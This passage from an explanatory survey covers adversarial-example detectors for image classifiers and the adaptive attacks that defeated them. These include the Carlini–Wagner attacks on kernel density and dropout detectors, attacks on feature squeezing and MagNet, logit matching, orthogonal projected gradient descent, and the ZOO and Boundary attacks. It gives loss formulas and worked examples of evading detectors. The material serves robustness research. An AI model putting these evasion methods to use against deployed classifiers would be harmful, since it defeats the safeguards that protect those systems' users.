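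The scheme caught the unmodified CW attack on MNIST but failed against it on CIFAR-10. There, the adversarial image scored higher than the original in 80% of cases, so the detector would have been more likely to reject the original. Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain the difference between the two datasets.

To break it on MNIST, they added a second loss:

$$\ell_2(x') = \max(-\log \text{KDE}(x') - \epsilon,\ 0)$$

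Carlini and Wagner set $\epsilon$ to the median value of $-\log \text{KDE}$ over the training images. If the median is 2 and an adversarial image has a value of 9, the extra loss is 7. The extra loss reaches zero once the image looks at least as typical as half of the training images. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example, then starts from that image and lowers the combined loss. This lets it use one value of $c$ to fool the classifier and another to get past the detector.

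The average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for the changes to become noticeable. The attack needed very little information about the defence. To save time, it computed the density from only 100 training images. When the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker had only the other 5%, the attack worked just as well at the same distance.

### Why the first attack on dropout failed

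Feinman and colleagues also proposed a detector based on dropout, a technique that switches off random units in a network during training. They left it on after training, so the same image could get a different answer each time. They argued that the answers would stay nearly the same for a natural image but vary more for an adversarial one.

Their measure of instability is the total variance of the probabilities over $L$ runs:

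$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \|F_r(x)\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x)\right\|^2$$

Suppose a two-class network returns 90% and 10% on half of the runs and 30% and 70% on the other half. $U$ is then 0.18. If it returns 99% and 1% on half of the runs and 95% and 5% on the rest, $U$ is 0.0008. With the threshold at 0.02 and half the units switched off in each run, the detector caught 96% of fast gradient sign and JSMA examples on MNIST, with fewer than 1% false positives. It caught 75% of high-confidence CW examples from an attacker who didn't know about the detector.

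Carlini and Wagner first tried a version of $G$ that replaces the detector's logit with $U(x) - \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. This version labels an input adversarial exactly when its instability $U(x)$ is above the threshold, as the detector does, but the search rarely found a successful adversarial example.

$U$ described the attacker's goal perfectly but was nearly useless for gradient descent because its slope was too uneven. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner had attacked with $G$ produce a logit, which changes fairly steadily as the image changes. $U$ comes from probabilities, so no single $c$ worked for the whole search, as with the probability-based losses in their 2016 comparison.

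Their solution ignores $U$. They draw $K$ networks at random, each with a fixed set of units switched off, and add up the margin losses:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

Suppose the attack samples three networks. The target trails by 2 logits in the first and by 0.5 in the second, and leads by 1 in the third. With $\kappa = 0$, the losses are 2, 0.5 and 0, for a total of 2.5. The total reaches zero only when all three networks return the target. If enough sampled networks agree, a new one probably will too. The slides describe this as minimising the expected loss of a randomised network.

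Even when the networks agree on the label, $U$ can be high. With two classes, if the target leads by 0.5 logits in half of the networks and by 5 in the other half, its probability is 62% in the first half and 99.3% in the second. $U$ is then about 0.07, well above the threshold. If the leads are 5 and 8, $U$ is close to zero. A higher $\kappa$ would therefore help the summed loss produce images that get past the detector. The final images were on average more stable than the originals, so the leads must have been large.

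The new loss fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time on MNIST, at an average distance of 3.68. Carlini and Wagner called this the largest distance any of the ten defences required, although they reported 3.81 for kernel density on MNIST. The draft gives an increase of 95% on CIFAR-10, where the images were still often indistinguishable from the originals.

In the final paper, Carlini and Wagner describe the dropout defence as not completely broken. They considered randomness the most promising of the ten ideas because it makes attacking the network about as hard as producing examples that transfer between networks. But an attacker can usually produce such examples. Images made with the summed loss on one network fooled another 90% of the time, and increasing the distance by 15%, to 4.23, raised that to 98%.

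### Blurring the image

The simplest of the ten schemes blurs each image before classifying it. Li and Li, who proposed it together with their PCA detector, called it "overly simplistic." The blur undid most low-confidence CW examples on MNIST, but not high-confidence ones with changes three times as large.

An attacker who knows about the blur doesn't have to make larger changes to the image. Averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels is a fixed linear operation, like the one a convolutional layer performs, so the attacker can treat it as the first layer of the network and run the CW attack on the combined network. Carlini and Wagner did this and found that the average distance didn't increase.

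### High confidence or new losses?

The blur defence gives the cleanest comparison between the two approaches, since high confidence tripled the changes to the image while an attack on the full defence did not increase them. The table shows the results for all ten schemes. Its last column shows how much the adaptive attack increased the average distance, according to the May 2017 draft.

| Scheme | Result of the unmodified attack | What defeated the scheme | Extra distance, MNIST / CIFAR-10 |
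|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | 98.5% caught | Ordinary loss on the defended network | 10% / 8% |
| Separate detector (Gong and colleagues) | 98% caught | Ordinary loss on $G$ | 11% / 24% |
| Inner-layer detector (Metzen and colleagues) | 81% caught, 28% false positives | Ordinary loss on $G$ | not tested / 34% |
| PCA on pixels (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Caught on MNIST, missed on CIFAR-10 | Changing only the top components | 0% / 0% |
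| Fewer components (Bhagoji and colleagues) | Not reported | Ordinary loss on the defended network | 0% / 0% |
| PCA on inner layers (Li and Li) | Close to guessing | Unmodified attack | 0% / 0% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (Grosse and colleagues) | Missed | Unmodified attack | 0% / 0% |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | Caught on MNIST, missed on CIFAR-10 | Added density loss on MNIST | 85% / 0% |
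| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | 75% caught | Loss summed over sampled networks | 85% / 95% |
| Blur (Li and Li) | 80% of low-confidence examples undone | Ordinary loss on the blurred network | 0% / 0% |

For dropout on MNIST, the increase in distance from 2.05 to 3.68 is 80%, not 85%. The zero for the scheme with fewer components means only that it did no better than an ordinary convolutional network.

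In the draft's introduction, Carlini and Wagner present the unmodified attack as a source of high-confidence examples and write that these make six of the ten defences "significantly less effective than believed". Six schemes did become much less effective in that test, but they attribute little of this to high confidence when they describe the experiments. For kernel density on CIFAR-10, they used the closest adversarial example to each image, which is a low-confidence one. They mention no confidence setting for maximum mean discrepancy or for PCA on inner layers, and they trained the inner-layer detector on the closest examples too. They describe high-confidence examples in this test only for dropout and blur. The fall from 96% to 75% for dropout doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the 96% comes from different attacks.

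High confidence helped more in the transfer tests, where the attacker can't measure how close an image is to the real detector's threshold. In these tests, it raised the attack's success rate against the inner-layer detector from 84% to 98%.

By November the emphasis had moved away from confidence. The final paper's abstract credits new loss functions with defeating all ten schemes, and the talk slides explain three of the attacks without mentioning confidence. This account fits the evidence better, but it is also slightly overstated. The unmodified attack defeated two schemes, and others required only the ordinary margin loss, applied to the whole defence, not just the classifier. Defeating the separate detector, the inner-layer detector, kernel density on MNIST and dropout required a specially built function or loss.

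### Advice for the next detector

Carlini and Wagner ended by recommending that designers of defences use fast gradient sign and JSMA only as a first check, since several of the ten schemes caught nearly all the examples from these attacks and then failed against a stronger one. They said designers should next build a differentiable function that is lowest when an image fools the classifier and passes the detector, and use it to attack the defence. A defence that fails this test should at least resist high-confidence examples that transfer from a substitute.

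Carlini and Wagner asked for results on more than MNIST. Defences tested only on MNIST tended to be weaker or completely useless on CIFAR-10, and some couldn't even detect the fast gradient sign attack there. Kernel density would have looked like one of the two best schemes in the study if they had tested it only on MNIST.

Besides both error rates, Carlini and Wagner wanted papers to report the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. Many of the seven papers had given a success rate at one chosen distance, and readers couldn't compare the defences because the distances differed. An average can obscure the fact that a defence protects most images well but leaves a minority almost unprotected, but it doesn't depend on a limit that the designer picks.

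Carlini and Wagner's last request was for source code, which they couldn't get for one of the defences they attacked. They released their own attack code under an open-source licence on a page titled *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*.

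## Have later detectors held up better?

Later detectors have mostly not held up better. Several caught nearly everything the unmodified CW attack produced, but attackers who knew how they worked got past almost all of them. Testing did improve. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that almost no designers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The paper then examines thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and presents a stronger attack on every one.

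### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on an image and on a simplified ("squeezed") copy, and rejects the image if the two outputs differ too much. One way to simplify an image is to round each pixel to fewer brightness levels. If the only levels are black (0) and white (1), a pixel changed from 0 to 0.3 is rounded back to 0. Another way is to apply a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood and so removes isolated dots. Rounding works best against attacks that change many pixels slightly, while the median filter works best against $L_0$ attacks, which change a few pixels a lot.

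The detector adds up the differences between the two lists of probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \|F(x) - F(\text{squeeze}(x))\|_1$$

Suppose an adversarial image gets 10% for cat, 85% for dog and 5% for fox, and its squeezed copy gets 80%, 15% and 5%. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, tested a detector based on a 2 × 2 median filter against all three CW attacks. It caught 99.3% of the adversarial examples on MNIST, with 1.7% false positives, and 95.3% on CIFAR-10, with 20.3% false positives. They attributed the false positives on CIFAR-10 to a poor classifier, which got only 78.3% of the test images right. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector, and expected adapting to be "non-trivial".

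The full paper, *Feature Squeezing*, combined two or three squeezers and used better classifiers. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector caught, at false positive rates of 4% on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on ImageNet. The CW attacks targeted the next class in the list.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% | 21% | 43% |
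| Iterative gradient sign | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| CW, $L_2$ | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| CW, $L_\infty$ | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| CW, $L_0$ | 91% | 98% | 98% |

On colour images, the detector did far worse against the crude older attacks than against the CW attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing fails to remove the older attacks' larger changes. The detector therefore did well against the CW attacks partly because their changes are small, which is their main strength.

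He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, adapted the $L_2$ attack to the detector. The median filter was easy to handle because they could treat it as part of the network. Rounding was harder because its slope is zero almost everywhere, so they left it out of the gradient, checked after each step whether the rounded image was still misclassified, and restarted from several random points.

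Against the full detector, He and colleagues ran two copies of the network, one on the plain image and one on the filtered image, and followed the gradients of both. They kept only images whose score, calculated with the rounded copy included, was below a threshold. The attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average $L_2$ distances they measured.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
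| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter alone | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Rounding alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Full detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter added nothing. Rounding helped, but the 0.945 for rounding alone on CIFAR-10 is probably too high, which suggests that the search was inefficient. An image that passes the full detector must nearly always fool the classifier after rounding as well, so an attack on rounding alone should need no more than about 0.601.

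The MNIST changes measured 4.76, above the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner had said people begin to notice, so it is hard to accept He and colleagues' description of them as still very small. On CIFAR-10 the changes were invisible, and the adversarial images had a lower average score than the originals (0.168 against 0.225), so the detector would have been more likely to reject the originals.

Xu and colleagues ran the adapted attack on their own MNIST detector, which had a much stricter threshold (0.0029 instead of 0.3076). The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted and on 24% when the target was the least likely class. Moving the black-and-white cutoff at random cut these rates to 17% and 8%. An attack on three cutoffs at once raised them to 47% and 29%, though many of the images were unrecognisable.

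They also clipped the changes to at most 0.3 per pixel, and the success rate fell to 1% or less. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack minimises $L_2$ distance and typically changed some pixel by about 0.8, so clipping removes much of the change. An attack designed for the 0.3 limit might do better. They had no results for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and MNIST favours the defence because its digits are already almost black and white.

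### Combining weak detectors

If one detector is easy to fool, several together might not be. He and colleagues tested this idea on two other combinations.

Abbasi and Gagné proposed an ensemble of specialists. For ten digits, it has one generalist classifier that covers every class and 20 specialists that each cover only some, chosen according to which digits adversarial examples often confuse. If the classifiers disagree, the system has low confidence in its answer and can reject the image. Warren He and colleagues attacked the ensemble by adding up the losses of all the classifiers that cover the target class, much as Carlini and Wagner had done for dropout. Every attack on MNIST produced a unanimous wrong answer, at an average distance of 2.50 from the original image, 81% more than for a single classifier.

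The other combination used three of the ten detectors from the 2017 study: Gong and colleagues' separate network, Metzen and colleagues' inner-layer detector, and kernel density. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. He and colleagues took the highest of the three detector scores, $D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$, and put it into the function $G$ in place of a single detector's logit. If the maximum is negative, all three accept the image. On CIFAR-10 the average distance rose from 0.11 to 0.18, still too small to see.

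To explain why the combination added so little, they made examples against each detector alone and tried them on the other two.

| Examples made to evade | Evaded separate network | Evaded inner-layer detector | Evaded kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

They concluded that examples transfer between detectors, which makes the attacker's task easier. The table only partly supports this. Kernel density had already missed the unmodified attack on CIFAR-10, so the high figures in the last column are weak evidence of transfer. Each of the two trained detectors caught about half of the examples made against the other. The attack beat the combination because it targeted all three detectors at once, and one small change was enough to evade them all.

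### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines a detector with a repair step. It is based on the idea that natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible images. Meng and Chen trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on natural images only, so the networks should copy natural images well and unusual ones badly.

The detector rejects an image that differs too much from its copy. On CIFAR-10 it also rejects an image if the classifier gives very different probabilities for the two. If the image passes, a "reformer" replaces it with an autoencoder's copy before classification, to undo changes too small for the detector to catch. Since neither part trains on adversarial examples, the defence isn't tied to a particular attack.

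Meng and Chen tested MagNet against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the defence. They counted an image as handled correctly if the detector rejected it or the classifier labelled it correctly. On MNIST, MagNet handled over 99% of $L_2$ examples correctly at every $\kappa$ from 0 to 40. High-confidence examples had transferred to the distilled network, but almost none succeeded against MagNet.

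On CIFAR-10, MagNet stayed above 80% for $\kappa$ from 0 to 100. The reformer repaired the images at low $\kappa$, and the detector caught them at high $\kappa$. Performance dipped in between, where the changes were too large to repair but too small to detect.

Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet could resist an attacker who knew its parameters. When they ran the CW attack on the classifier and reformer together, it succeeded every time. To defend against an attacker who knew how the autoencoders were trained but not their parameters, they proposed training many different autoencoders and choosing one at random for each use.

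They tried this with eight reformers on CIFAR-10, leaving out the detectors. Examples made at $\kappa = 0$ against one reformer fooled that reformer almost every time, but the classifier was still over 90% accurate with any of the other seven. With a randomly chosen reformer, accuracy was about 81%, as expected if the attack works only when the defender picks the reformer it targeted.

An attacker who knows that the defender picks at random has no reason to target only one reformer. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and attacked them together:

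$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \sum_j f(R_j(x')) + d \sum_j \max(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\ 0)$$

$R_j$ is a reformer and $D_j$ is a detector with threshold $\tau_j$. The first sum adds up the usual margin loss $f$ over the reformers' copies of the image. The second adds a penalty for each detector that still flags the image. The attack searches for $c$ and $d$ at the same time.

To allow for differences between their copies and the real defence, Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 1, so the target class had to lead by one logit after every reformer. They also made their detectors stricter, flagging 1% of natural images where the defender's would flag 0.1%. The table gives success rates and average distances for random targets.

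| Images | Success against MagNet | Distance without MagNet | Distance with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

MagNet increased the required change by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Since $\kappa$ was only 1, high confidence can't explain much of the attack's success. An image that fools 32 independently trained autoencoders will probably fool another one trained in the same way.

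The same paper covers APE-GAN, a defence that also tries to repair images before classifying them. An attack using the ordinary CW loss on the repair network and classifier together succeeded every time. The "repaired" images were at an average distance of 5.8 from the originals, compared with 4.3 for the adversarial images before repair, so the attack had made the repair step increase the distortion.

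An attacker who didn't know about MagNet could still get past it by measuring the change differently. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) used the elastic-net attack, which adds the sum of the absolute pixel changes (the $L_1$ distance) to the CW objective. They made the examples on an undefended network, without querying MagNet. About 90% of the examples got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the CW attack at its best $\kappa$.

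That 52% is far worse for MagNet than the original results. Lu and colleagues had to train their own copy of MagNet and couldn't reproduce Meng and Chen's figures. Their elastic-net examples had larger $L_2$ distances than the CW examples, 2.8 against 1.5 on MNIST, so some of the elastic-net attack's advantage may come from making bigger changes. On MNIST, both attacks worked best at a mid-range $\kappa$ of 15, where the reformer was already failing and the detectors weren't yet effective.

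### Tests for too little and too much confidence

An obvious way to try to fix MagNet's dip is to leave no gap between the examples a detector catches because they are close to the boundary and those it catches because they are far beyond it. Tramèr and colleagues attacked two detectors that take a similar approach.

*The Odds are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues (2019), adds random noise to an image many times and measures how much the winning class's lead falls on average. For the winning class $y$ and a rival $i$, the fall is

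$$\left[Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[Z(x+\delta)_y - Z(x+\delta)_i\right]$$

The detector rejects the image if the fall is unusually large for any rival.

Suppose a natural image has a lead of 6 that drops to 5 under noise, a fall of 1. A CW example made at $\kappa = 0$ might start with a lead of 0.1 and end up 4 behind, a fall of 4.1. A PGD example might start with a lead of 30 and drop to 12, a fall of 18. The detector catches both. The designers had tried making PGD examples resistant to noise, which helps somewhat, but the initial lead can still be abnormally large.

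Tramèr and colleagues chose a natural image $x_t$ from another class and copied its logits:

$$\text{minimise } \|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

If the attacker wants "dog" and a real dog image has logits of 1, 7 and 3 for cat, dog and fox, the attacker searches for an adversarial example with those same three logits. The confidence setting controls only the gap between the top two classes, whereas matching all the logits gives every class a natural score, so the detector finds nothing unusual in the starting logits.

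Roth and colleagues reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8 brightness levels. The logit-matching attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attack's examples. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and required more computation caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also matched the average logits under noise, detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate. They add that logit matching would probably not work if the classifier were robust, because its logits are much harder to imitate.

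*Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, by Hu and colleagues (2019), uses two tests. The noise test rejects an image if random noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much. The step test runs a gradient attack on the image and rejects it if changing the label takes too many steps. Low-confidence adversarial examples should fail the noise test because they lie close to the decision boundary, and high-confidence ones should fail the step test because they lie too far from it.

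Natural images can pass both tests because random noise rarely points towards the nearest boundary, while a gradient attack moves directly towards it. The designers hoped that no adversarial image would pass both. But their thresholds had to accept natural images, which left a range of positions that an attacker could aim for.

The designers had tested an adaptive attack that added up four losses, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could lower all four together. They also found that the designers' version of PGD left out the sign operation, which normally keeps steps the same size however small the gradient is. The gradient of cross-entropy can be below $10^{-5}$ on an image the model classifies confidently, so their attack could barely change such an image. The detector's step test used the same code to judge how far an image was from the boundary,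 so it had the same flaw.

The successful attack avoided losses for the two tests altogether. It made a high-confidence example $x'$ with 100 steps of ordinary PGD, then searched along the straight line back to the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1 - \alpha)x$$

Suppose the boundary is 0.5 units from the original and $x'$ is 4 units away. An image passes the noise test if it is at least 0.3 past the boundary, and the step test if it is at most 1 past it. Any point between 0.8 and 1.5 units from the original therefore passes both. The attack tries the midpoint, 2, which passes the noise test but fails the step test, so the attack moves back towards the original. The next midpoint, 1, passes both. If a midpoint fails only the noise test, the attack moves outwards instead. (The written description of the algorithm appears to swap these two updates.) If an image fails both tests, the attack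 makes a new $x'$ and starts again.

In effect, the attack finds the right level of confidence for each image by trial and error. It cut the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images.

Kalita and Singh used the same idea in 2026 for their consistency score, which is meant to detect images whose labels change under mild edits. They tested it with a PGD attack that did not target the score. An attack that included the edits, as He and colleagues' attack did with the median filter, would be a harder test.

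### Why adding two losses can fail

Many adaptive attacks on detectors minimise a weighted sum, $L(x') + \lambda g(x')$, where $L$ is the loss for fooling the classifier and $g$ is the detector's score, which is negative when the image passes. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that such attacks often fail even when there is an image that would fool both the classifier and the detector.

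Suppose, for example, that an attacker can make up to 10 units of change to an input. Each unit used against the classifier lowers its loss by 1, and each unit used against the detector lowers its score by 1. The loss and the score both start at 4, and the attack succeeds once both are below zero. Using 5 units against each would work.

Minimizing the weighted sum doesn't lead there. If $\lambda$ is below 1, each unit lowers the sum most when used on the classifier, so the search uses all 10 there. The classifier's loss falls to −6 and the detector's score stays at 4. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the reverse happens. At exactly 1, useful and useless splits give the same sum. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste". In real networks the slopes also change during the search, so a $\lambda$ that suits the start may not suit the end.

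Their simpler remedy, selective gradient descent, lowers the classifier's loss until the image has the target label, and then lowers the detector's score. If the image loses the target label, the attack goes back to lowering the classifier's loss. In the example, it uses a little over 4 units on the classifier, which leaves enough for the detector.

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attacks had partly avoided the same problem. In the attack on MagNet, both losses have a cut-off, so the search gains nothing by further lowering a loss that has reached its goal. The attack on the function $G$ also switches between goals. The search wastes the most effort on losses with no cut-off, such as cross-entropy.

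Switching goals can still fail if each step undoes the previous one, which happens when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes the conflicting part of each step. While it is working on the classifier, it uses

$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\, \nabla g$$

This direction is at right angles to the detector's gradient, so a small step along it leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. (The published formula, read in the usual notation, projects onto the wrong gradient, but the text makes the intention clear.)

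For a two-pixel image with $\nabla L = (1, 1)$ and $\nabla g = (-1, 0)$, an ordinary gradient step of $(-1, -1)$ lowers the classifier's loss $L$ by 2 but raises the detector's score $g$ by 1. Removing the component of $\nabla L$ along $\nabla g$ leaves $(0, 1)$, and a step of $(0, -1)$ lowers the loss by 1 without changing the detector's score. When the attack targets the detector, it instead removes the component of $\nabla g$ along $\nabla L$. If the two gradients are exactly opposite, the subtraction leaves zero and the method has no direction to follow.

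Bryniarski and colleagues used these attacks on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. One was the honeypot defence, which trains a classifier with deliberate weaknesses. An attack should find these weaknesses first, and the detector recognises the pattern of activity that they cause. Against the fast gradient sign method, the detector ranked an adversarial image as more suspicious than a clean one 99.4% of the time.

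The table gives success rates against the honeypot defence on CIFAR-10, with random targets and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. An attack counts as successful only if the image gets the target label and passes the detector.

| Attack | Detector with 5% false positives | Detector with 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' evaluation | 2% | not reported |
| Selective gradient descent | 99.8% | 50.5% |
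| Orthogonal gradient descent | 100% | 93% |

At the usual false positive rate, selective gradient descent was enough on its own. The orthogonal step helped only when the defender would reject half of all natural images. The 2% comes from a different evaluation, so the table doesn't measure how well a carefully tuned weighted sum would have done. Across all four detectors, Bryniarski and colleagues cut the protected classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detectors did worse than random guessing at telling adversarial images from clean ones.

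### Training the detector against its attacker

A defender can also use adaptive attacks to train the detector. Metzen and colleagues tried this in 2017, and Yin and colleagues (2020) took it further in a defence called asymmetrical adversarial training. They trained a separate detector for each class to accept natural images of that class and reject altered images of other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a class and that class's detector decides whether to accept the image. In the other, the detectors' scores determine the class.

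Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to withstand their attacks, but they found one mistake in its evaluation. After fooling the classifier, the designers' attack raised whichever wrong-class detector's score was highest. However, only the detector for the class the classifier chose matters. If the classifier outputs "dog", raising the fox detector's score doesn't help the attack.

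Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class, used the margin loss until the classifier chose it by a small lead, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for each wrong class and kept the best result. On CIFAR-10, with 5% false positives and changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the attack cut accuracy from 30% to 11% for the version with a separate classifier and from 55% to 37% for the other version.

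Further steps and restarts lowered the figure by only about one more percentage point, so 37% may be close to the true value. This defence is one of the few in this history to keep part of its protection, but it still did worse than ordinary adversarial training of a classifier, which involves no detector.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes a newer method of the same kind. The attacker changes the image to fool both the classifier and the detector, the defender updates the detector to catch it, and the two steps alternate. The attack can use the orthogonal method of Bryniarski and colleagues. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly, so the detector learns only from the examples that the training attack finds, and a stronger attack may find others.

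Training on ordinary CW examples is a lower bar, and the *FlowPure* detector of 2025 did not fully clear even that one.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can be used to build a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$, though the classifier would not run in a reasonable time. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to correct classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

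The construction is short:

1. Take the input, which an attacker may have moved by up to $\epsilon/2$.
2. Search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label that the original classifier gives to that image.

The search will find an image, because the unaltered image is within range and a good detector accepts it. If it finds a different image, that image is at most $\epsilon/2$ from the input and therefore at most $\epsilon$ from the unaltered image. Since the detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$, it accepts an image in that range only if the classifier labels it correctly, so the label is right whichever image the search finds.

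The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the detector is robust to changes of 8 brightness levels, the search has to cover changes of up to 4 levels in either direction, so each value has nine options and there are about $10^{2931}$ images to check. A gradient search could examine far fewer, but it might miss the accepted image that the proof relies on.

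The result is still useful for checking claims about detectors. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, so a very good detector implies a very robust classifier that needs little data. Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built. It is much more likely that the designers had tested their detectors with weak attacks than that they had made such a breakthrough without noticing.

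The amount of computation the search needs also limits the conclusion. The proof doesn't turn a fast detector into a fast classifier, so efficient robust detection might be possible even if efficient robust classification isn't. The proof also doesn't produce any images that fool the 12 detectors, so showing exactly how each one fails still requires an attack designed for it.

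## How do attacks that see only the model's answers compare with it?

The CW attack needs access to the whole network because it calculates gradients through every layer. A commercial service usually returns only a list of probabilities or a label. To measure how much this limits an attacker, researchers run the CW attack and an attack that uses only these outputs on the same network, then compare the size of the changes they need. If the CW attack needs a change of 0.2 and the restricted attack needs 0.3, the missing information has made the change 50% larger.

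This comparison works only if the CW attack gets close to the smallest possible change. An attacker with the whole network can also run any attack that uses only the model's answers, so full access can't be a disadvantage. If an answer-only attack finds a smaller change than CW does, as one did in 2017, the CW search must have missed the smallest change.

### Estimating gradients from scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, kept the CW objective and replaced only the parts that need access to the network. Since a service doesn't return logits, they used the logarithms of its probabilities:

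$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} \log F(x')_i - \log F(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

ZOO's loss is the margin loss computed from log-probabilities instead of logits. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the logits, because the softmax divides every class's exponential by the same sum, which cancels in the subtraction. In practice, the two versions differ if probabilities round to zero, as they do on a distilled network, and ZOO would then have nothing to measure.

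To estimate the slope for one pixel, ZOO asks the model about two copies of the image, one with the pixel slightly brighter and one with it slightly darker:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ selects pixel $i$, and $h$ is 0.0001. If the loss is 3.0002 for the brighter copy and 2.9998 for the darker one, the slope is 2.

The CW attack gets the slopes for all pixels from one backward pass through the network. ZOO would need 536,406 queries to estimate them all for Inception v3, so it estimates and updates only 128 pixel values at a time, using 256 queries per step. On ImageNet it also searches for a coarse 32 × 32 pattern and enlarges it to cover the image, which reduces the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072.

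The table gives average $L_2$ distances for the CW attack and ZOO.

| Network | CW, untargeted | ZOO, untargeted | CW, targeted | ZOO, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.48 | 1.50 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.380 | 0.399 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.37 | 1.20 | not tested | one image only |

Losing access to the gradients hardly mattered on the small images. ZOO's average change for targeted MNIST attacks was slightly smaller than the CW attack's, but that average leaves out the 1.1% of attempts that failed. On Inception v3, ZOO's changes were about three times as large as the CW attack's, and it failed on 11% of images. Part of that gap comes from the limits that Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues set to save time: 1,500 steps, the coarse pattern and a fixed $c$ of 10. Even 1,500 steps take 384,000 queries. For one difficult targeted attack, which changed the model's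 label from "bagel" to "grand piano", they allowed 20,000 steps, or about 5 million queries.

A service can interfere with this kind of attack by altering the scores it returns. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) note that score-based attacks still typically minimise a margin loss, and their defence distorts the margin that the attacker sees. In one example, when the true label's real margin falls from 3 to 2.8, the reported margin falls from 4.5 to 4.36. But when the real margin falls from 2 to 1.7, the reported margin rises from 1.8 to 1.89, so the attacker can't tell which steps have helped.

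An earlier defence of this type used a smoother distortion. Fu and colleagues attacked it by alternately minimising and maximising the reported loss, switching each time progress stopped. This cut the defended model's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their own defence held up better against the same method, but it never changes the label, so it has no effect on attacks that use only the label.

### Walking along the boundary

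The Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced in 2017, was the first effective label-only attack on large image classifiers. Researchers call such attacks decision-based or hard-label attacks. Most attacks start at the original image and look for a way across the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack starts on the far side and works its way back:

1. Start with an image that already has a wrong label. Random noise will do for an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack starts with a photograph of the target class.
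2. Take a small step in a random sideways direction, keeping the distance to the original image the same.
3. Ask the model for a label. If the image no longer fools it, discard the step and try another.
4. If the image still fools it, take a small step towards the original and ask again. Keep the new image only if it still has a wrong label.
5. Repeat until even tiny steps towards the original fail.

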